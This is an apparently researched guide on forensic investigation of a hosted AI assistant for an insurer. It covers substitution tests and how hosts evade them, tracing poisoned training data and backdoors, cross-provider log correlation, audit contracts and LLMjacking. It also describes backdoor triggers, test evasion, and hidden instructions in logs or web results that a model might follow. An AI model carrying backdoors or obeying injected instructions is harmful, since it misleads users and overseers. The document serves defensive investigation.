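A host can send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of a quantised copy, Gao's test did no better than chance. To detect mixing 95% of the time, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds of questions and a substitute that answered at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the model. Substitutes closely related to the original model are the hardest to detect. *API-TAIL* detected no substitution when the previous release of a Qwen model, hosted by its own developer, answered 10% of requests under ordinary user settings. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help.

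A host may also recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. Fixed, published questions are the easiest to spot. The insurer can make this harder by writing new questions, wording them like real requests and sending them among its normal traffic. Asking a model its name tells the insurer little, because a host can instruct it to give a different name.

The host also controls what else the tester sees. A tester can identify a model more precisely with log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each piece of text was, than with its answers alone. According to Cai and colleagues, neither Bedrock nor Anthropic provided them in March 2025. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check that needs the host's cooperation. The tester and host share the seed that determines the model's random choices, which leaves much less room for a plausible substitute.

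Protected hardware is harder to evade, provided the model itself runs inside it. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. The customer also needs a trustworthy hash of the right weights, and only Anthropic could supply one for Claude.

None of the output tests can rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the tester never sends the trigger, the altered model may answer every question as the original would.

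The insurer could test Claude on Bedrock by comparing it with Anthropic's own interface, using the latter as the trusted copy. For Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues instead trusted Bedrock and tested resellers against it. A match would show that the two services behave alike, but both could be running the same poisoned model.

Testing should start before an attack, because a test run afterwards applies only to the model in use that day. The insurer could send a fixed set of questions every week and store the answers with its logs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to monitor a service like this at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable tests, using inputs for which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the answers. However, announced updates will trigger the test as well as secret replacements.

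### Tracing poisoned training data

Suppose the letter-sorting model recommends immediate payment whenever a letter contains a certain odd phrase. If the contractor kept the training letters, it can look for the ones responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method for this. The software groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately forget one group. If the bad behaviour remains, that group was not needed for the attack, and the software sets it aside. It repeats this on the rest until only the suspect examples remain.

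Across six kinds of poisoning attack, the method flagged more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and more than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. But the tests used image recognition and malware detection models, which are far smaller than today's language models.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) later adapted parts of this approach to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated how an output's probability would change if a given training passage had counted for more. They did this for models with up to 52 billion weights, but could score only a selection of the training passages. The estimates are approximations, and checking them by retraining a model of that size would be very expensive.

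OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. It works for the institute's own models because their training data is public. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the output.

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An investigator who read a random sample would almost certainly miss them, but one who knew the trigger phrase could search for it. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so an attacker with a subtler aim might need more documents. The study did not trace a real attack on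 a commercial model.

### What a customer can do without the training data

The insurer can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the system at a time:

1. Repeat the request that produced the bad answer about 50 times with the same settings, and count how often the answer recurs.
2. Disconnect the document store and repeat. If the bad answer disappears, a retrieved document is a likelier cause than the training data.
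3. Send the same requests to the model from before the fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version misbehaves, the insurer should ask the contractor for its training letters and their hashes.
4. Try the same model version through another host. If only one host's copy misbehaves, the insurer should suspect altered weights, a substitute or hidden instructions.
5. Try an earlier version of the model, which may show when the behaviour first appeared.

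Repetition matters because a model may misbehave only some of the time. If a bad answer appears in one run out of ten on average, 50 runs in a row would all be clean only about 0.5% of the time.

The insurer can take all five steps for the letter-sorting model because it has the file and can download the original. For Claude, it can disconnect its documents, try another host and try any earlier version still on sale, but it can't get a copy from before Anthropic's own fine-tuning. If the fault appears at every host with no documents attached, only Anthropic can search the training data for the cause. The insurer can send Anthropic the exact request, the suspected trigger, the model version and the dates, and move its assistant to a version that doesn't show the fault.

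## Connecting records held by several cloud providers

Before the insurer can send a provider the exact request that went wrong, it has to find that request in several companies' records. Each company records only its own part, in its own format.

### Three records of one request

Suppose that on 20 November 2026 policyholder 5520 complains that a stranger knows about their claims. The cause is a conversation on 3 November, in which policyholder 5519 was using the assistant. The application called Claude on Bedrock, Claude requested a claims lookup, and the application sent the lookup to the database vendor. The investigator doesn't know this yet, but the three companies hold these entries:

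| | Insurer's application log | AWS's content log | Claims vendor's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-03, model called 14:03:07.0 UTC, lookup sent 14:03:11.0, result received 14:03:11.4 | 2026-11-03, 14:03:07 UTC | 03/11/2026, 15:02:51.2 |
| Caller | user_id: 5519 | identity.arn: assistant-prod | acct: insurer-api |
| Number | Run 7731, step 2 | Request 9c41e7 | Query 20418 |
| Content | Lookup of policy 5520 | Prompt and the model's tool request | Read 14 claims of client 88213 |
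| Kept for | 12 months | 90 days | 30 days |

The investigator starts with the vendor's log, which lists every account that opened the claims. The entry shows only "insurer-api", an account that the assistant shares with the software that the insurer's claims handlers use. AWS's entry shows a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on with a temporary key. These keys often expire within an hour, so to learn which program received the key, the investigator also needs the CloudTrail entry from when AWS issued it.

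The request numbers don't match either. Middleware, a monitoring company, explains that services often generate a new number for each request they receive and don't pass it on.

The investigator could match the entries by time, but the vendor's clock is 20 seconds slow and shows local time. Converted to UTC, its entry reads 14:02:51, so the lookup seems to come 16 seconds before the model call that led to it. If the insurer sends the vendor 40,000 queries a day, or about 28 a minute, allowing for an error of half a minute either way leaves about 28 candidates. The vendor can confirm that its client 88213 is policy 5520, which rules out most of them, but not a query from a claims handler who opened the same file at about the same time.

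A program that searches all three logs must treat "user_id", "identity.arn" and "acct" as labels for the caller. A guest article in VentureBeat gives the example of an employee who logs in from San Francisco at 10:00 and opens a cloud resource from New York at 10:02. This may point to a stolen password, but software can detect it only if it can identify which fields in the two logs hold the person, time and place.

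Some entries may be missing or incomplete. Many services save detailed traces of only a sample of requests. If the three companies each kept one in ten, chosen independently, only one request in 1,000 would have a trace at all three. Bedrock moves long prompts to a separate file, and another company might cut them short. The entries also expire on different dates. The vendor deletes its entry on 3 December, so the investigator has 13 days to ask for it.

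### A number that travels with the request

The insurer can avoid most of this guesswork by attaching one number to the request and having every company record it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a line called "traceparent" that one service adds to its request to another:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The 32 characters after them are the trace number, which stays the same throughout the request. The next 16 identify the sender's current step, and the last two show whether the sender may have recorded the request.

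In the example, the application would create the trace number when the policyholder's message arrives and send it with the lookup. The vendor would record the trace number and the insurer's step number, then create its own step number for any further service it calls. An investigator could then search each log for the trace number to find the related entries, and use the step numbers to see which call led to which.

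The step numbers also establish the order of events when clocks disagree. If the vendor's entry lists the insurer's step as its parent, the lookup came after that step began, whatever the timestamps show. The investigator can also measure the difference between the clocks. The insurer sent the lookup at 14:03:11.0 and had the result by 14:03:11.4, so the vendor must have handled it in between. The vendor recorded 14:02:51.2, so its clock was between 19.8 and 20.2 seconds behind the insurer's. The investigator can apply the same correction to the vendor's other entries from that afternoon.

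For Bedrock, the insurer can put the trace number in the content log's metadata field. It should also save the request number that AWS returns with each answer, so that it can find the matching CloudTrail entry.

Tool calls needed a separate rule because many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which can run without web requests or send several tool calls over one connection. A trace number attached to the connection would then be missing or would cover several calls, so MCP puts the number inside each message. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this convention among the changes in its 28 July 2026 specification, though some software already followed it. MCP's official software kit for the Ruby programming language passes the trace number through unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol,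 which connects agents to the programs people use them from, follows MCP so that two sides don't use different names for the same number.

The W3C standard has been final since 2020. Microsoft and Google employees helped edit it, and both companies' tracing products accept it. AWS documents its own header, "X-Amzn-Trace-Id", for requests to AgentCore. A provider may accept a trace number for performance monitoring but leave it out of its audit log, so the insurer should check both the monitoring product and the audit log.

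A trace number doesn't prove who sent a request. W3C warns that an attacker could send requests with copied trace numbers until the monitoring data is unusable, or mark every request for recording to run up the victim's bill. The investigator should therefore confirm each match with the credentials, the time or the content. A thief who calls Bedrock directly with a stolen key may send no trace number, so an AWS entry that matches nothing in the insurer's log deserves attention.

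### Shared names for the same facts

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, publishes standard names for what AI software records, such as "gen_ai.request.model" for the model the caller requested. AWS, Microsoft and Google all build their agent tracing on OpenTelemetry, but these names are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* instructs existing software to keep using the older names by default. Two services can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but record the provider in different fields, so a search for one name will miss the other service's entries.

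Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A correctly named field can still contain the wrong value. OpenTelemetry cautions that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, and recording software may assume that OpenAI supplied the model.

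The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS and the security company Splunk announced in 2022, covers security events in general, such as logins, file access and permission changes. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI models, token counts and message roles, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a machine-readable copy of the schema, includes a type for text that a security product may have cut short, so an investigator can tell a short prompt from a truncated one. OCSF events can also carry trace numbers. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* shows how to record an agent's tool use as an OCSF event so that existing security software can read it.

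Support for OCSF is uneven. Amazon Security Lake, AWS's store for security data, converts some AWS logs to OCSF automatically, and products from Splunk, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can produce or read it. Google's security product accepts OCSF but translates it into Google's own format, and Google was still adding fields for one type of event in November 2025, according to its *Change log for OCSF*. Microsoft's Sentinel also has its own format. An insurer that uses all three clouds will still have to translate some records, and each translation can drop a field.

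OCSF is not yet an international standard. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to ratify it by June 2026. The *Executive Summary* (2026) of the June meeting of ITU's security group does not list OCSF among the texts the group approved or put forward for approval. In August the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision of the draft, according to ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026), and Russia submitted a paper on "critical issues" in it. Companies can use OCSF without ITU's approval, but a customer can't yet cite an ITU standard for it in a contract.

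### Sending every model call through one gateway

Instead of placing a gateway only between the assistant and Bedrock, the insurer could send every application's model calls through one. Each call would go through these steps:

1. The application signs in to the gateway with its own identity and passes along the policyholder's session number.
2. The gateway creates a trace number, or continues the one it received.
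3. It records the prompt, the time and the caller in one format.
4. It calls the model with a key that only the gateway holds, and adds the trace number wherever the provider accepts one.
5. It records the answer and the provider's request number, then returns the answer to the application.

The gateway gives the insurer one clock, one set of field names and one retention period for model calls, even if the insurer uses Claude on Bedrock for one task and a Google model for another. It also solves the problem of shared credentials on the insurer's side, because it identifies which application made each call.

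To stop calls from bypassing the gateway, the insurer should give the keys only to the gateway and set the provider's permissions to reject calls from other network addresses. An agent that a cloud provider runs as a finished service may call its model inside the provider's network, in which case the gateway records only the question and the final answer. The gateway also holds every key and conversation, so a break-in there is worse than one in a single application. If the gateway fails, every assistant stops.

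Gateways are already on sale, and the insurer can use one without waiting for a provider to adopt a standard. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, includes one that continues a trace from any authenticated caller and lets its operator control how much text it exports, according to OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context*. The ITU group agreed only in June 2026 to start work on common functional requirements for security gateways for AI services.

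| Remedy | Maturity in late 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | Final standard | Microsoft's and Google's tracing products, MCP |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In development, no official release by August | Agent tracing at AWS, Microsoft and Google builds on OpenTelemetry |
| OCSF | In use since 2023, ITU version still a draft | AWS, Splunk, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Google converts it |
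| Gateway | Products on sale, ITU requirements just begun | Any provider whose calls the customer can redirect |

### What shared formats can't fix

According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), traces often break because a service along the way loses the trace number or starts a new trace. The standard requires services to pass the header on, but lets them replace the trace number to protect privacy. A vendor that replaces it can still record both the old and new numbers, which preserves the link for an investigator without revealing it to the next company. If the vendor won't do this, the insurer has to match records by request numbers and times.

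The law may also prevent a record from leaving the country where it is stored. European data protection law restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, and a prompt about a burst pipe can contain a name, an address and a medical condition. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An investigator can often work around such limits by asking local staff to search the records. Staff in Frankfurt, for example, can search the Frankfurt log for a list of trace numbers and report which ones appear, without sending the conversations abroad. Trace numbers are random and W3C forbids putting personal information in them, so they are easier to share than prompts. They aren't necessarily anonymous in law, though, because the insurer can link each one to a policyholder.

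Cloud companies also serve many customers from the same machines. If the claims vendor's server writes the queries of 200 insurers to one file, the vendor can't give that file to one insurer without exposing the queries of the other 199. The insurer instead receives an extract and has to trust whoever made it. A Merkle tree could prove that each line in the extract is genuine, but not that the extract is complete. Numbering each customer's entries separately would reveal omissions. An outside auditor could also compare the extract with the full file.

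### How far researchers have tested this

Researchers have proposed using language models to read cloud logs, but the published tests are much simpler than the insurer's case. *Cloud Investigation Automation Framework (CIAF)* (Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, 2025) divides an investigation into six steps, from noticing an incident to presenting the findings, and automates them with a model that follows fixed templates. In the test, a ransomware script ran on one Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, and the model received the machine's performance measurements, such as the number of active threads and the free disk space. The model's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and recall (the share of attack records it found) were both about 93%.

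The researchers launched the attack themselves and recorded when it ran, so they had correct labels for comparison. All the data came from one machine at one provider, in one format. Their *Automating Cloud Security and Forensics Through a Secure-by-Design GenAI Framework* (2025) used both AWS and Microsoft logs, but in separate experiments. Neither study tested whether the method can match one provider's log entries to another's.

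An AI service's logs can contain text from attackers, and a model used to match records across providers might follow instructions hidden in that text. The investigator should give the model no tools and check its matches against the original entries.

The insurer can test how well it can join records. It could pick 100 past requests at random from its application log, ask each provider for the matching entries, and count how many requests it can follow from start to finish. If it can follow only 60, it has some idea of its chances in a real investigation, and the 40 failures show which company or setting to fix first.

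### One store or several

The insurer can copy every company's records into one store, or leave them where they are and search each store separately. Software can send one search to several stores. Agbabian announced in *Paving the Way for Unified Cybersecurity* that Splunk's customers could search data in Amazon Security Lake without first moving it to Splunk.

A central store is expensive for agent records. Moving the 2 terabytes a day in the earlier example out of a cloud would cost $180 a day, at an assumed nine US cents per gigabyte, on top of the $1,000 for indexing. A single breach of the store could also expose everyone's conversations, and storing the data centrally may break rules on where it must stay. However, a central store is faster to search because one search covers everything, and it offers more control because the copies survive after a provider deletes the originals.

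Leaving each provider's records in its own store avoids the cost of transferring them and limits what one break-in exposes, but a search across the stores can't finish until the slowest one responds. A vendor that answers requests by email may take days. A complete search also requires every store to be available. If three stores are each available 99% of the time and their outages are independent, all three are available together about 97% of the time. Without a shared trace number, the investigator has to retrieve thousands of entries from each store to compare their times, which removes much of the benefit of leaving the records in place.

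A third design sends the central store only a short index entry for each request. The entry contains the trace number, the time, the caller, each provider's request number, a hash of the text and the text's storage location.

| Design | Cost for the agent example | What one break-in exposes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | About $1,180 a day for transfer and indexing | All conversations | One search |
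| Separate stores | No transfer, but charges at each store | One company's share | As fast as the slowest store |
| Central index, text left in place | Less than $1 a day on top of the separate stores | Who called what and when, but not the text | One search to find a request, longer to fetch its text |

The estimated cost of the index is based on one kilobyte per request and a million requests a day, or one gigabyte a day. The index is probably the best choice for most companies in the insurer's position, though it doesn't stop providers from deleting the text. On 20 November, it would have given the investigator the vendor's query number within minutes. The insurer could then have asked the vendor to preserve query 20418 before it expired on 3 December.

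## Securing records and audit rights by contract

The claims vendor can ignore the insurer's request to preserve query 20418 unless a contract or a law requires it to comply. If their contract covers only price and service hours, the vendor can delete the entry on 3 December without breaching it. The insurer therefore has to secure its right to evidence when it buys the service, while the vendor still wants its business.

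### The clauses an investigation depends on

| Clause | What the supplier should promise | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Copies of all entries about the customer's account, within a set number of days | The vendor sends a summary that nobody can check |
| Preservation on request | To exempt named records from deletion | Query 20418 disappears on 3 December |
| Notice of incidents | A warning within 24 to 48 hours | The customer learns of the attack after other companies have deleted their records |
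| Notice of logging failures | The dates and types of missing records | An investigator takes an empty log as evidence that nothing happened |
| Help with root-cause analysis | Engineers who answer written questions and repeat requests | The customer knows what the model did but can't find out why |
| Audit and inspection | Access for the customer or its auditor, including after an incident | The customer has only the supplier's word |
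| Same duties for subcontractors | Contracts that pass on all of the above | The vendor replies that its hosting company has the log and won't share it |

Tucker Ellis' *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026), a law firm's guide for corporate buyers, recommends most of these clauses but none that covers failures of the log itself, such as the unannounced fault in Copilot's audit log. It also recommends that vendors provide "meaningful model explainability" where a model's output affects decisions such as underwriting. A vendor could argue that almost any explanation meets that standard. The insurer would do better to specify the help it needs, such as running a saved prompt 50 times on the same model version and handing over the answers.

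A preservation clause can be short:

> Within 24 hours of a written request that identifies records by time, account or request number, the supplier will copy those records to storage outside its normal deletion schedule. It will keep the copies for 180 days and give them to the customer on request.

This costs the vendor little, because it covers a few records and not the whole log.

Notice periods add up along a chain of suppliers. If the vendor's hosting company has 48 hours to warn the vendor, and the vendor has 48 hours to warn the insurer, four days can pass before the insurer hears of an incident. Each period usually starts only when the supplier becomes aware of the incident, which may be months after the attack. A contract also protects only the parties to it. If an AI agent breaks into a third party's website, the site's owner is often not a customer of the agent's maker and has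 no contract to rely on.

### What the main providers' standard terms promise

Most standard promises about incidents follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report breaches without undue delay and to allow audits. Providers set out these duties in a data processing addendum to the customer's contract.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* promises notice of an incident within 48 hours and reasonable cooperation with the customer's own investigation. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets no deadline in hours and offers reasonable help in complying with data protection law. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* promises to describe the incident, the affected resources and the measures taken. AWS's terms for its European Sovereign Cloud (2025), a separate service run by EU-based staff,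 promise only the information AWS can disclose given restrictions such as confidentiality. Microsoft must give notice within 72 hours, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026).

| Provider | Notice of a breach | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Within 48 hours | Customer may audit once in 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it |
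| OpenAI | Without undue delay | Customer may audit once a year if data protection law requires it; OpenAI may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Without undue delay | Customer instructs AWS to carry out AWS's own yearly audit |
| Google Cloud | Promptly and without undue delay | Customer may audit if privacy law requires it; Google may charge a fee and object to the auditor |
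| Microsoft | Within 72 hours | Microsoft arranges its own at least once a year |

The promises of notice would not have helped with the leaked claim history, because Anthropic, AWS and Google each define an incident as a breach of their own security. In the insurer's case, the assistant used valid credentials, so nobody broke into AWS. A thief using a key stolen from the insurer would not be breaking into AWS either. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

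The addenda of Anthropic, AWS and OpenAI also don't require the companies to preserve particular records when a customer asks, or to report a fault in a log. OpenAI's *OSA Security Measures* list an audit trail of requests to access its production data stores, and Anthropic logs what its employees do in its systems, but neither company's addendum gives customers a right to copies. Anthropic keeps security logs for "appropriate timeframes", so a customer can't tell from the contract how long an entry will be kept.

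The audit rights are narrower than they first appear. Under AWS's terms, a customer exercises its audit right by telling AWS to perform the audit it already performs every year, with auditors AWS chooses. itemis, a German software company, quotes the same arrangement from AWS's general addendum. If AWS declines a request for a different audit, the customer may end the contract but still won't have the missing evidence. Google counts reading its certificates and reports as one way to conduct an audit. OpenAI treats the results of a customer's audit as OpenAI's confidential information, so the insurer should get permission in advance to show them to regulators and courts.

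Microsoft's addendum covers only environments that Microsoft and its subcontractors control (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also excludes Bing searches that a customer's application makes through Foundry. Hidden instructions often reach an agent through web search, so a customer may lack the addendum's protections at the point where an attack began.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all promise to impose duties similar to their own on subcontractors and accept responsibility for them. But if a provider has no duty to preserve records, this promise doesn't require it to impose one on its subcontractors. Subcontractors can also change quickly. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 Microsoft cut its notice of new AI subcontractors from six months to 30 days, though customers can keep a new one switched off until at least six months after the notice. A customer that objects may have to cancel a whole product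 suite, including email.

A provider that breaks a contractual promise may owe the customer little. Anthropic's commercial terms limit most liability on either side to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses. If the insurer paid $60,000 in fees over that period and lost a $2 million lawsuit because a record was missing, it could recover at most $60,000.

Such limits are common, according to figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published them through Stanford's CodeX centre in 2025:

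| Term | AI vendors' contracts | Online software or market generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor guarantees that the service matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor claims more rights to use data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

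Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample or explain how TermScout selected them. None of the figures shows how often customers obtain audit rights or access to logs. The figure for guarantees about documentation is the most relevant, because a customer with such a guarantee might have had a claim when Datadog found that Copilot Studio did not log actions that Microsoft's documentation described as logged.

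### What DORA adds for banks and insurers

An insurer in the EU has stronger grounds to ask for more. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). Article 28 keeps the firm responsible for the risks its suppliers create and requires it to plan, based on risk, how often to audit and what to cover.

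Article 30 requires every ICT supplier to agree by contract to help with an incident related to its service, either free or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. If exercising these rights would affect the supplier's other customers, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

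A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. Lalone and Watson (2026), in *Opening pan-DORA's box*, explain that each firm decides which of its functions qualify, so two firms may classify the same service differently. The insurer might decide that it can manage without a chat assistant for a week, and so lose the legal basis for demanding an audit. It should also consider what the assistant can access, because a system that reads claim histories can do serious damage without going offline.

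Firms that use the same supplier can share the cost of an audit. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, confirmed in *DORA 252* (2025) that a group of firms may appoint one auditor for a pooled audit. Each firm's board remains responsible for approving the auditor, scope, method and frequency. Each firm must also keep the right to run its own audit.

ESMA (2025), the EU's securities markets supervisor, says that a firm may agree to limit how often it audits a supplier, for example to once a year, but that the supplier may not impose the limit. The limit must still allow an extra audit when the firm needs one, for instance because it doubts that the supplier is performing the contract properly. OpenAI's standard limit has no exception for an incident, so a bank using OpenAI for a critical function would need different terms. Anthropic's exception for signs of non-compliance comes closer to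 what ESMA requires.

In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of the critical ICT providers they oversee directly. It included the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. This oversight may improve a provider's general security, but it doesn't entitle the insurer to the record of a particular request.

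*Risk.net* reported in *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights* that many firms had to negotiate before the list of critical suppliers existed. According to Lalone and Watson, negotiations have been especially hard with suppliers not designated as critical, because DORA doesn't bind them directly. These suppliers include model providers outside the list, even when a bank depends on their models. Some firms assigned whole teams to rewriting contracts.

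On 31 July 2026 the three authorities issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. According to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, the statement asks financial firms to keep complete inventories of their systems, including AI components, to detect intrusions faster and to test their ability to recover. Goodwin expects providers to face more detailed questions about how their models fail, how they report incidents and which subcontractors they use. The statement imposes no new legal duties on model providers, so the insurer can cite it when asking for better terms but can't use it to compel a provider to hand over logs.

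### Why providers resist audits

Providers have good reasons to refuse some requests. For example, AWS doesn't usually let customers inspect its data centres because an inspector could endanger machines that many customers share, according to a security questionnaire on RELAYTO, a document-hosting site.

Complete logs can also reveal a provider's trade secrets and defences. They may show which requests its filters catch and which they miss, so a customer could learn from them how to misuse the model undetected. The number of customers is also a problem. If 10,000 business customers each spent two days a year auditing the same provider, about 80 audits would be under way every working day.

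These arguments are strong against physical inspections, unrestricted access to logs and thousands of separate audits, but weak against giving the insurer the log entries for its own account after an incident. Those entries mainly concern text the insurer sent or received, and the provider can withhold its filter details. Anthropic's addendum states that a specific customer's data is easy to identify, so separating it should be feasible.

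If an entry would expose other customers or a secret defence, the insurer and the provider could appoint an independent examiner. The examiner would read the original records under a confidentiality agreement and answer the insurer's written questions, such as whether anyone changed the model between two dates. The insurer would still have to trust the examiner, but would not have to rely on the provider's summary. Pooling routine audits reduces the burden. If the 10,000 customers formed groups of 100, the provider would face 100 audits a year.

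### What an audit report can't tell an investigator

Providers usually offer an independent report or a certificate instead of audit access. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists SOC 2 Type 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme and several ISO standards. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, such as its rules for granting access and keeping logs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

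| Report or certificate | What it covers | Period | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Security controls, and others the provider chooses to include, such as privacy | A past period, often 12 months | An independent accountant |
| C5 Type 2 | Controls against the German government's criteria for cloud services | A past period, often 12 months | An independent auditor |
| STAR for AI | Controls for AI services, based on the AI Controls Matrix | The date of the assessment at the lowest level | The provider itself at the lowest level, an outside certifier above it |

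The insurer is investigating a conversation from 3 November 2026. Suppose the vendor's latest SOC 2 report covers October 2025 to September 2026. That period ends a month before the leak, and the next report may not appear until late 2027. The vendor can supply a letter stating that its controls have not changed since September, but no auditor has checked that statement.

Even a report for the right period covers controls, not individual events. An auditor typically tests a sample. If a fault loses one log entry in a thousand, an auditor who checks for 25 randomly chosen events will find all 25 entries about 98% of the time. The auditor can then correctly conclude that the vendor's logging process works, even though the entry the insurer needs is missing. The insurer also can't learn from the auditor's opinion who made query 20418 or which document led the model to request it.

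An audit report may not cover the AI service a customer uses. Google's reports, for example, apply only to the services on a published list, so customers have to check that theirs is included. Certificates are less informative than reports because they usually state that a company met a standard without giving the test results.

A SOC 2 report can still help an investigator. It lists the tests that failed, so the insurer may learn that the vendor had trouble retaining logs that year. It also lists the controls that customers have to operate themselves, which may include switching on a log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a company does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and to ask whether vendors must prove they have fixed the problems an audit found.

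### What a small customer can do

OpenAI demands much more from its suppliers than it offers its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report even suspected incidents within 48 hours and to provide audit logs on request. OpenAI may review a supplier's relevant books, records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Suppliers must also hold their subcontractors to security rules at least as strict.

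These terms show that such clauses can work for at least some technology companies. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a supplier with a few large customers can answer requests for logs more easily than one with many small customers. But bargaining power also matters. Microsoft's *GSA Commercial Supplier Agreement Terms* give the company the right to check, on 30 days' notice, that customers comply with their software licences. Anthropic can change its standard commercial terms on 30 days' notice, while a customer needs a signed amendment to change them.

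A small insurer is unlikely to persuade AWS to rewrite its contract. It has better options:

- Negotiate hardest with smaller suppliers. The insurer may be one of the claims vendor's largest customers, and the vendor holds the record that is about to expire.
- Ask for an existing amendment before proposing a new one. Bechtle's *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, from a German technology reseller, includes amendments for customers with a duty of professional secrecy.
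- Join other customers in a pooled audit, or ask a trade association to negotiate for its members.
- Compare incident terms before choosing a provider. A fixed 48-hour deadline and a promise to cooperate with an investigation are worth more than a longer list of certificates.
- Keep its own content logs and send model calls through its own gateway, so that it depends on fewer promises. This is essential under zero data retention.

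Lalone and Watson suggest that firms prepare standard clauses and fallback versions before negotiating. The insurer could first ask for its own audit, then accept a pooled one, and finally settle for an independent examination after an incident. It should hold out longest for the preservation of its own entries and access to them, because no later audit can recover a record that the supplier has deleted.

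The insurer also has to manage its existing terms. AWS sends incident notices to the customer's administrators and makes the customer responsible for keeping their contact details current, so a warning may go to someone who has left the company. Providers often replace their terms. Microsoft published an edition of its addendum in May 2026. It also offers one dated November, along with archived editions (Microsoft, 2026). The insurer should save a dated copy of each supplier's terms.

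If the contract has no preservation clause, the insurer should still ask in writing, at once, for the records to be preserved. In some countries, notably the United States, a court may penalise a company that destroys evidence after learning that a lawsuit is likely. The insurer can also rehearse the process before an attack by asking the claims vendor to preserve and return the record of a harmless test query. A vendor that takes three weeks to answer would have missed the 13-day deadline for query 20418.

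## Detecting misuse of a hosted model from its logs

The insurer can ask a supplier to preserve a record only once it knows something has gone wrong. It learned of the leaked claim history from a policyholder's complaint, 17 days after the event. If a thief runs models with the insurer's key, no policyholder has a reason to complain, so the first warning may be the monthly bill. To find out sooner, the insurer needs software that searches its logs continuously. Detection rules describe suspicious patterns, and the software sends an alert when log entries match one.

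### Stolen access to models

The term LLMjacking, for using stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victim's expense, comes from a report by Brucato (2024) for the security company Sysdig. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reported that its researchers had seen attackers make a few hundred calls a day to Bedrock for months, but counted 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts they analysed were role-play, much of it sexual. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that criminals were reselling such access as sexual chat services, some of which included role-play of child abuse.

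The cost to victims has grown with the price of the best models:

| Published | Cost to the victim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over $46,000 a day | Sysdig's calculation for Claude 2 |
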